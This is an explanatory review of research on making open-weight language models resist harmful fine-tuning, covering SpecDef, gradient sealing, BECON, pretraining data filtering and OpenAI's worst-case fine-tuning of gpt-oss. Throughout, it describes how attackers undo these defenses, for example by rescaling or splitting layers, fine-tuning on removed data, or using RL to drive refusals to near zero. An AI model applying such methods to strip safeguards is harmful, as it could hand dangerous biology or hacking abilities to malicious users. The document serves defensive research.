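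Rescaling changes the curvature of the loss from 1 along both weights to 0.0001 along a and 10,000 along b. Gradient descent overshoots by more and more when the learning rate exceeds about 2/L, where L is the largest curvature, so rescaling lowers the largest stable rate from 2 to 0.0002.

A learning rate that low is too small for the rest of the network. If a third weight with a curvature of 1 also has to change, a rate of 0.0001 moves it only 0.01% of the remaining distance at each step, so covering 90% of the original distance takes about 23,000 steps. At low numerical precision the weight may never move, because each update can be lost to rounding. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, 1 + 0.0001 rounds to 1.

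Rescaling doesn't always slow training, though. If b is the only weight that has to change, its large gradient makes up for the low learning rate, and one step at 0.0001 takes the output to 2. An attacker can also compare the sizes of the layers' weights and rebalance them, which is why *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) considers such defenses trivially broken.

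### Inflating singular values

Rosati and colleagues considered two other ways to slow training. A developer could look for weights from which gradient descent gets stuck at a high loss, but such weights are rare in large networks and very hard to find. Or the developer could move the weights further from any harmful solution, but fine-tuning usually needs to move them only a short way. An experiment in *Safety Anchor* (2026) supports the second objection. A model regained harmful abilities even when the researchers kept its weights within a distance of 1 of their starting values, while harmless training normally moved them more than 2.

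That leaves curvature. A real layer has a weight matrix W instead of a single weight, and its *singular values* are the factors by which it stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. Rosati and colleagues proved that

L ≥ σ(A) σ₁(W) σ(C) cos θ₁ cos θ₂

where σ₁(W) is the largest singular value of W, σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values from the computations on either side of it, and the cosines measure how well the directions line up. The proof uses the Hessian, the matrix of all the loss's curvatures. One part of the Hessian describes how changing one layer alters the gradient of another, and by the chain rule that part contains the weight matrices between the two layers as factors. The whole Hessian's largest singular value is at least as large as that of any part. Inflating W therefore raises L, unless the directions line up so badly that a cosine is close to zero.

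Their method, SpecDef, does this in three steps:

1. Choose a few layers and decompose each weight matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values.
2. Multiply the largest singular values by a number α to get Σ′, and replace W with W′ = UΣ′Vᵀ.
3. Insert a new layer, UΣ(Σ′)⁻¹Uᵀ, directly after W′ to cancel the change.

If the singular values are 3 and 1 and α is 1,000, the first becomes 3,000 and the new layer shrinks that direction by a factor of 1,000. SpecDef needs the extra layer because most language models have activation functions between layers, which would prevent two existing layers from canceling exactly. The method involves no training and took under 15 seconds for ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B. Scores on general tests changed by at most about a point, even with α at one billion.

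### What ordinary attacks achieve

The researchers first retested earlier defenses on versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, counting the training steps needed to reach 60% on biosecurity questions. TAR held the score at 31% for 510 steps at the lowest of five learning rates, but the model reached 60% in 66 to 126 steps at the other four. Every earlier defense they tested failed at at least one learning rate.

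They then applied SpecDef to five layers of a model that had unlearned the material. With α at 10,000, no run reached 60% at any of the five rates. Each run wrecked the model within about 20 steps, at least doubling its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Rosati and colleagues count this as a success for the defense. Optimizers designed to cope with uneven curvature didn't overcome the defense either. The best of them, Muon, failed in every run once α reached 100,000.

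A weaker version of SpecDef can help the attacker. In a test on harmful requests, an unprotected model took 293 steps to reach 60% harmfulness at the lowest learning rate. With α at 1,000, the average was 33 steps, although at least one run damaged the model. Larger gradients speed up training as long as the steps stay stable, as happened when b was the only weight that had to change. Here, α had to reach one million before every run failed at every learning rate.

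SpecDef also has a serious practical drawback because it blocks training on all data. A business that tried to teach the model about insurance would wreck it too.

### What it costs to undo

Theorem 7 in the paper shows that, in standard networks, a developer who wants to raise the curvature without limit has to change the weight matrices, where the change is more obvious. Each part of the Hessian is a product of input data, slopes of activation functions, and weight matrices. The theorem assumes that the data have a maximum size and that the activation functions' first and second derivatives never go much above 1, so data and activation functions can raise L only up to a fixed ceiling. The researchers extend the argument to attention and normalization layers under further assumptions, and allow that a very exotic architecture might be an exception.

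Theorem 8 gives an upper bound on the extra layers an adversary needs to reverse the change. Let M be the largest singular value in any of the network's n weight matrices. An adversary can replace a matrix with two whose product is the same. If one of them has a largest singular value of r, the other needs at least M/r, so the larger of the two values is smallest when both equal √M. With k matrices, the best possible value is M^(1/k), so one million becomes 1,000 with two matrices, 100 with three and 10 with six. Doing this throughout the network takes at most (k − 1)n extra layers. The developer can square M with almost no effort, but the adversary then needs only twice as many matrices to reach the same value.

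This theorem limits the size of the matrices but not the curvature. In the two-weight network, splitting 100 into 10 × 10 leaves the curvature along b at 10,000, because the network still multiplies b by 100. Also splitting 0.01 into 0.1 × 0.1 lowers the largest curvature to 100. So whether training recovers in a real model is partly an empirical question.

When Rosati and colleagues used SpecDef to inflate one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an adversary could restore training by adding one layer with α at 100,000, two with α at one million and three with α at one billion. Undoing SpecDef took more computing resources when they had applied it to every layer of SmolLM2-360M, a very small chat model. The adversary then needed a model about four times as large as the protected one with α at 100,000, and about ten times as large with α at ten million. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the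 time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. At that speed, 100 steps take less than 13 minutes, and many gaming graphics cards have enough memory. A tenfold increase would be a much bigger obstacle for a 70-billion-parameter model, which few individuals could train even at its normal size.

An adversary who doesn't know about SpecDef may try many learning rates and get only unusable models. One who does know may not need to do the work described in Theorem 8, because multiplying W′ by the layer after it gives W again. The researchers acknowledge that SpecDef isn't secure against this. The theorem matters more for a future version that hides the change better, since there would still be a known upper limit on the work needed to undo it.

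### Flat regions instead of steep ones

Rosati and colleagues say their result rules out this whole approach as a way to achieve security, but the theorems cover only defenses that work by raising the largest curvature. TAR, RepNoise and the other earlier methods don't seem to do that. Models protected with them had singular values close to those of an unprotected model, and several of the methods appeared to work by leading the attacker's training into a flat region where gradients are tiny.

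Flatness was easier to defeat. Mildly inflating the protected models' singular values, by much less than SpecDef does, made their gradients large enough to learn from. A model with RepNoise had not reached 60% on the biosecurity questions after 510 steps, but after this change it reached it in an average of 26 steps. TAR held up somewhat better, with models averaging 51% after the change, and at least one run damaged the model.

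*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* introduced a more targeted way to shrink gradients. Language models contain *gates*, units that control how much of a signal passes through a layer. When a gate's input is far below zero, its output barely responds to small changes, so little gradient gets through. The developer briefly trains a disposable copy of the model on forbidden material to find the gates that open most, then trains those gates in the original model to stay closed on such material. Other terms in the training loss suppress forbidden answers and preserve ordinary abilities.

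A small example from the paper shows why this could help. Let the output be wu, with w = 0, so the output is zero for any u. If the attacker wants an output of 1, one step with learning rate η raises the output by ηu². Reducing u from 1 to 0.1 therefore makes the first step a hundred times less effective without changing the released model's output. But in this example the attacker could undo the reduction by multiplying u by ten, which also leaves the output at zero.

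The measured effect was much smaller. In a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, sealing reduced the chosen gates' average response to forbidden material by about 23%, and ten rounds of hostile training reversed most of that reduction. The researchers also measured how much of each forbidden answer the model could complete correctly. During the attack, this score rose from 4.6% to 5.8% without sealing and from 3.4% to 5.4% with it, so the gap shrank from 1.2 percentage points to 0.4. They acknowledge that this doesn't show slower learning. On a 9-billion-parameter model, five rounds of training on facts the developer hadn't used brought the score to 93% with the full defense and 91% with no defense.

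Gradient sealing doesn't raise the largest curvature, so Theorems 7 and 8 don't apply to it. This is little advantage, because ordinary training already reopens the gates. Nobody has reported testing gradient sealing against the change that defeated RepNoise.

### Slowing only the harmful training

SpecDef would be more useful if it slowed only harmful training. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, had already worked out when this is possible in a simple case where a fixed matrix θ processes the inputs and the attacker trains only a final linear layer. The curvature for that layer is θᵀKθ, where K summarizes the directions in which the training inputs vary. Training is usually slower when the *condition number*, the largest curvature divided by the smallest, is higher.

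Suppose K has the entries 100 and 1 for harmful data, but 1 and 100 for ordinary data. Both condition numbers are 100. If θ multiplies the first direction by 10, the harmful entries become 10,000 and 1, while the ordinary ones become 100 and 100. Training on harmful data now has a condition number of 10,000, and training on ordinary data has one of 1, the best possible. But if both kinds of data vary most in the same directions, no θ can slow training on one and speed up training on the other. This is a problem for refusal, because harmful and harmless requests share so much language. An informed adversary could also undo θ by applying its inverse.

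Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to language models with a method called BECON, described in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. They point out that a high condition number isn't enough if the harmful loss is still steep where the attacker starts, as happened in the two-weight network when only b had to change. BECON therefore also trains the model onto a plateau, where one step of harmful training barely lowers the harmful loss. Their theorem assumes a bowl-shaped loss and training on all the data at once, neither of which holds for language models.

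Most of the protection came from the plateau. When a fifth of a customer's data was harmful, the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning was 23.9% with ordinary safety training, 20.1% with the curvature terms alone, 10.4% with the plateau alone and 3.7% with both. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B when all the data was harmful and the attacker kept fine-tuning.

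| Defense | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 50 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |

BECON worked much better than the other two defenses for the first ten epochs, but by epoch 100 all three were almost equal. Nguyen, Le and colleagues conclude that it slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it. The protected model could still learn ordinary tasks, although it scored four or five points lower on two of four general tests. The adversary could overcome BECON with longer ordinary training, without using Theorem 8.

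Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, avoid the problem by assuming a weaker adversary. They insert a fixed layer that blocks the gradient from any example whose activations resemble those of known harmful examples, and a second component that restores the model's normal outputs. This kept attack success close to its level before fine-tuning, but the tests exclude attackers who delete, bypass or replace the protected part. A provider might be able to prevent this with encryption or special hardware. It can't if the weights are fully open, for the same reason that it can't protect a network with zero gradients.

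### What delay is worth

Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the defense, from security, where somebody is. For safety, a defense that only slows harmful changes can still help a lot. A customer who fine-tunes a model for a few epochs and doesn't mean to weaken its refusals won't look for a way around BECON. Gradient sealing also kept a small advantage after harmless training on economics. When attacked afterwards, the sealed model completed 5.1% of the forbidden answers, compared with 6.5% for the unprotected one.

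The researchers expect even a large training cost to deter only people with little skill or money, not a state that wants help with a weapon. It may not deter unskilled people for long either, because they can download a model from which someone else has removed the safeguard. If 5,000 people try to remove it and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%, and that person can upload the result. An adversary who added layers to get past SpecDef can multiply them back together after training, so the shared model doesn't have to be larger than the original. People can also share the code for removing the safeguard, which makes the next removal easier.

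Slowing down fine-tuning helps more when the attacker wants something that nobody else will publish, such as a model trained on private data for one particular crime. Each such attacker has to pay for their own training, although they can reuse someone else's method of getting past the defense. A delay can also be useful if it gives other people enough time to prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws that a model could help to exploit, but thirteen minutes isn't long enough. Rosati and colleagues suggest looking to encryption, and to hardware that checks what it is running, to keep a determined adversary out altogether.

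## Is it safer never to teach a model the dangerous knowledge?

It is safer for facts, although the advantage is limited. A model that never learned a dangerous subject is harder to misuse than one that learned it and was then trained to hide it. But someone who has the missing material can still teach it to the model, in some cases for less than $100. Keeping bad examples out of the training data has also done little to prevent bad dispositions, such as a willingness to help with crimes.

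The case for filtering starts from evidence, cited by Casper and colleagues, that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining. Deeb and Roger found that unlearning often only hides that knowledge. If filtering keeps a model from ever learning the dangerous material, fine-tuning has nothing to uncover and must teach the subject.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training language models from scratch with and without text on a hazardous subject. They chose biology relevant to biological weapons, using published research that is fairly harmless in itself as a stand-in. Their filter has two stages:

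1. A program searches every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had picked out of papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stay in the training data.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, checks the rest and removes those it rates as hazardous.

A stronger version skips the second stage and discards every document with two or more of the terms. In tests, the word search caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but at most 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, so the strong filter also removes a lot of harmless biology. The weak filter used the word search alone for most of the training and added the classifier for the last part, where the data contained more science. Even running both stages on all the data added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

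The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, whether or not the data was filtered. To test their knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used the biology questions from WMDP, but a model could score 46% on these by always choosing the longest answer, when random guessing should score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped 405 of the 1,273 questions, which three other models had all answered correctly when given only the answer choices. In a second test, they left the list of choices out of the prompt and compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer.

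| Model | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, choices hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over random guessing when the answer choices were visible, but did about as well as guessing when the choices were hidden. Training on about 99,000 ordinary multiple-choice questions raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by the same two points, so lack of practice with the format doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores.

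The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's activations on hazardous text. Before any attack, the two worked about equally well. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology papers. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of the best methods applied after training. Filtering did worse than circuit breaking against only one kind of attack, which altered the model's activations while it answered multiple-choice questions. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to that attack.

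Ten thousand training steps is still a small obstacle for anyone who has the data. Those steps used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the number used in pretraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the amount of training needed to recover the lost knowledge, and estimates that one such run costs about $50.

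O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the harder part. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they cover only a harmless stand-in for the dangerous material. Collecting the dangerous material itself would probably take more expertise, though nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need. A state weapons program might already have it, but a lone amateur probably wouldn't.

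The models in this study were also weak. The unfiltered one scored 43.0% on the harder multiple-choice questions, compared with 64.6% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the filter had only a modest amount of hazardous knowledge to prevent. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from related ones.

### Knowledge from outside the model

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Models with circuit breaking did not, which is another reason to combine the two methods. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models before supplying the abstract, the defenses failed in every model, including those that combined both methods.

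How much this weakness matters depends on where the information comes from. If an attacker can find it with a search engine, the model adds less, though it may still help by explaining the material or applying it to the attacker's problem. A company that keeps its weights private could use the same weakness to its advantage by giving a filtered model access to a restricted library only for users the company trusts.

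O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false knowledge. They had another model write two altered versions of the hazardous papers, one with subtle errors and one scrambled almost into nonsense. They then added these texts to the last part of training. This slightly slowed relearning as measured by multiple-choice questions. In the other tests it didn't help, and it often raised the model's score on hazardous biology.

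False statements can't teach true facts, so the researchers suspect that the extra biology text helped the models guess better. They also suspect that rewriting each paper separately produced errors that didn't form a coherent false belief. Slocum and colleagues' successful experiments support the second explanation, because all the documents for a false fact treated it as true.

### Does missing information guarantee slow recovery?

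In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on SpecDef, question whether missing information explains the filtered models' resistance. They consider a developer who wants to guarantee that an attacker will need many training steps. The guarantee would be based on the mutual information between the model's weights and the harmful data, which is zero if the filter removes all of that data and the remaining data are independent of it.

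Let τ(θ) be the recovery time, the number of steps an attacker needs to bring the loss on harmful data down to some chosen level, starting from weights θ. The guarantee would be a number B(I) that depends only on the mutual information I. Rewriting the weights without changing the model's outputs leaves I the same but can change the gradients, as in the network with two weights. The guarantee must therefore hold for the fastest version:

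B(I) ≤ min τ(θ′)

where θ′ ranges over all such rewritings of θ.

A small example shows how low this limit can be. Suppose the input x is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is x itself, and the model outputs ax. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so its output is always zero and carries no information about the correct answer. The attacker's loss is ½(a − 1)², and its gradient at a = 0 is −1. One step with a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1, and the model then gets every answer right. Even when the mutual information between a model's outputs and the correct answers is zero, that alone can't guarantee that an attacker will need more than one step.

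The opposite can also happen: a model can retain information that barely affects its outputs. Suppose training on one harmful example moves a weight to 0.1 if the label is positive and to −0.1 if it is negative, and each later safe example shrinks the weight by 10%. After 20 safe examples, the weight is only about 0.012 or −0.012, but its sign still matches the label.

O'Brien and colleagues base their claim on experiments and never offered the guarantee that these proofs rule out. The proofs also don't show that fine-tuning, however fast, can produce a fact when neither the released weights nor the attacker's data contain any information about it. It can't, because the weights after an attack depend only on the released weights, the attacker's data and chance. In the small example, the attacker's data supplied the rule, which was simple enough to learn from a single training example. Thousands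 of unrelated details about laboratory work would require much more data. Filtering may therefore affect what data an attacker needs more than how many steps the attack takes.

Rosati and colleagues also posed a more direct challenge by experimenting on the Deep Ignorance models. They rescaled the attention layers so that each model gave the same outputs as before but learned at a different speed. They then trained the models for 293 steps on WMDP biology questions, holding out 100 questions for testing. The table shows the median number of steps and the average final scores over three runs.

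| Model | Steps to reach 60% on training questions | Final score on training questions | Final score on held-back questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Strong filter, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter, rescaled to learn quickly | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling required one pass over some of the weights and no training. It let the filtered model match the unfiltered one on the training questions and made the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the original results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization."

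That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment showed. The experiment did not repeat the original attack, which trained on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps. In the shorter test, the filtered model reached 60% only 25 steps after the unfiltered one even without rescaling, so there was little delay to explain. The test also used all 1,273 WMDP questions, including the 405 that other models could answer from the choices alone, so some of what the models learned may have been how to guess.

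The comparison is also incomplete, because the researchers didn't try to speed up the unfiltered model, even though they argue that the fair test is between the fastest version of each. On the held-back questions, the faster filtered model scored six points below the unfiltered model as released, although with 100 questions a gap of that size could be noise. The slowed unfiltered model isn't a safe substitute for a filtered one. It gives the same answers as the original, so it has the hazardous knowledge even before any fine-tuning.

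The experiment does show that a change that takes little effort can make a filtered model learn faster, so the number of steps the model withstands in one test is a poor measure of its security. The same change had a larger effect on a very small model after unlearning, cutting its recovery from 280 steps to 25, though in only one run. In their discussion, Rosati and colleagues describe their result as a limit on guarantees based on information alone, and say that filtering can still be useful. That description summarizes their evidence better than the statement about artifacts does.

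### Filtering in protein models

Biology models provide another test of filtering, in a setting where attackers can easily get the missing data. A protein is a chain of amino acids that researchers write as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns to fill in hidden letters. Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, trained protein language models of the ESM-2 design, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They removed different sets of viral proteins from the training data. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the data. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11%.

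Filtering kept larger models from improving much on viral proteins but barely affected their improvement on other proteins. One test compared the models' predictions about the effects of mutations with laboratory results, using a correlation score where 1 is perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, the score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, the score rose by 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it.

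But the loss was uneven across viruses. Retroviruses accounted for over three-quarters of the accuracy that the largest filtered model lost at filling in viral proteins. Filtering had almost no effect on predictions about mutations in the virus family that includes influenza. An average over all viruses can therefore hide a group for which filtering does little.

Fine-tuning on the removed proteins brought the performance back. Restoring the largest model's ability to fill in hidden letters was hardest, taking 12 to 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor and costing $47 to $79. Smaller models needed much less time and money. Larger models needed more data to recover because filtering had left them further behind. The researchers had expected them to need less, because larger models learn faster.

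By a standard estimate of training compute, recovery took less than half a percent of the computation used for pretraining. If that proportion held for a model that cost $100 million to pretrain, recovering the lost ability would cost up to about $400,000, or about $60,000 at the 0.06% from Deep Ignorance. Nobody has tested filtering on models near that size, so these figures are rough guesses.

Ordinary fine-tuning also restored some of the ability. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which still scored 0.091 higher. Deep Ignorance found no such recovery, but its benign fine-tuning used general Wikipedia text, which is much less related to the subject that had been filtered out.

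The study trained each model only once and measured predictions rather than the ability to cause harm. Its results also reflect that the protein sequences are public, so an attacker does not have to collect them. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most dangerous biological data, because their models needed data from a virus family to predict its proteins well.

Other work on biology models suggests the same. Maiwald and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Black and colleagues in which fine-tuning on viral genomes restored some abilities to Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had excluded those genomes from its training data. Scale AI reports that hazardous knowledge may persist in filtered biology models even without such fine-tuning, and that common techniques can recover it. Most specialized biology models lack even this protection. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of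 biological AI models* found safeguards of any kind in 1.4% of notable ones, compared with 95% of leading language models.

### Can pretraining do more than leave a gap?

A developer could also train the model during pretraining to be worse at the subject being filtered out. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data but also mixed in steps of gradient *ascent* on it, which change the weights to raise the loss on that text. To bring a 1-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the Deep Ignorance models, the $50 attack would cost about $1,000. Having to find 20 times as much specialist text might hinder the attacker more than the added cost. Stronger suppression also made the model worse at predicting the text it was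 meant to learn, but this trade-off improved in larger models.

A developer can also train the dangerous knowledge into a separate part of the network and delete that part before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this produces two models from one training run, so a developer could give vetted scientists the complete version. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, such methods have worked only at small scale so far.

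### Why filtering suits facts better than dispositions

O'Brien and colleagues also tested two small chat models that Maini and colleagues had trained, one on ordinary data and one on data without toxic and harmful text. Filtering alone made the model only slightly more resistant to hostile fine-tuning, and it made the model much more likely to give harmful answers when the prompt contained examples of them. Circuit breaking helped both models.

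Maini and colleagues had suggested that a model needs to understand harmful behavior to avoid it. That doesn't explain why filtering worked for biology, so O'Brien and colleagues distinguish between knowledge and *propensities*, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, and a model without them usually can't work it out. A propensity such as toxicity or compliance requires no precise knowledge, so removing a small set of documents won't prevent it. This is a hypothesis, and the two models had only 1.7 billion parameters, but the rest of the evidence fits it.

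An attacker also has to teach more to a model that lacks dangerous knowledge than to one that only refuses to share it. A model trained to refuse harmful requests is already able to comply, so the attacker only has to change which response it gives, and Qi and colleagues did this with ten examples. To teach a missing laboratory procedure, the attacker has to supply the materials, the quantities and the order of the steps.

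Filtering training data is an especially poor way to make a model honest. A model that knows the true answer to a question can lie by giving a different one, and it doesn't need to have read anything dangerous to do that. Lies also appear in novels, news reports and court records, so a filter would have to remove an enormous amount of useful text. The resulting model might be worse at recognizing deception and still not be honest, because removing examples of lying doesn't teach it to tell the truth. A developer has to train honesty in, perhaps by adding good examples during pretraining as *Alignment Pretraining* did, and later training can weaken it like any other trained behavior.

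Some dangerous abilities fall between these cases. Breaking into a computer system requires some specialist facts, but also programming, planning and persistence, which developers want a model to have. Filtering out the specialist facts would probably leave most of that ability in place.

### Measuring the worst case before release

Since filtering can't guarantee safety, a developer can also try to find out, before releasing a model, what an attacker would gain from it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of a skilled adversary with good data and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

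They first used RL to reward the larger version of the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model's scores on general tests held up. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, using specialist questions and practice in searching the web, and in cybersecurity, using 264 hacking challenges from public competitions.

OpenAI judged the results against two standards. The first was its own "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already placed its o3 model below that level, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on all the company's biology tests except one, where it scored one point higher. In tests with SecureBio, an outside organization, the two models scored about the same. The second standard was the models people could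 already download. On the SecureBio tests, gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from China, when both could search the web.

After cybersecurity training, the model's scores on professional hacking challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and it solved none of the longer simulated break-ins without hints. Most of its failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too early, rather than a lack of specialist knowledge.

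The study also contains indirect evidence on filtering. OpenAI had filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without that halving. This doesn't contradict Deep Ignorance, because halving a dataset doesn't remove facts that also appear in the remaining half, and the two OpenAI models probably differed in other ways.

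Wallace and colleagues may have underestimated the worst case. They didn't pretrain the model further on the documents that had been filtered out, which is the most obvious attack on a filtered model, and they acknowledge that doing so might have produced further gains. Their training data were also limited, and their tools were simple. But they didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so gpt-oss may add even less to what attackers already had than the comparison suggests. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* says these results contributed to the decision to release the model.

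Such a test also goes out of date. Training methods and tools have improved greatly since August 2025, and anyone can apply them to the same published weights. A test before release should therefore leave a margin for better attacks.

Developers have continued to work on both approaches. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Anthropic that removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The filtering preserved the model's useful abilities and cut its lead over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, a substantial reduction that still left two-thirds of the lead.

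The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with the safety organization Concordia AI, calls filtering one of the most durable defenses. It also considers worst-case fine-tuning necessary before an open release, and recommends new tests whenever the training data, methods or tools change significantly. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026. Selected security partners tested it first, then Z.AI offered wider access through its own service, and it published the weights only after completing its safety tests.

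Staged release gives a developer time to act on a bad result, but it doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that if each new model is compared only with those already available, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level in small steps.
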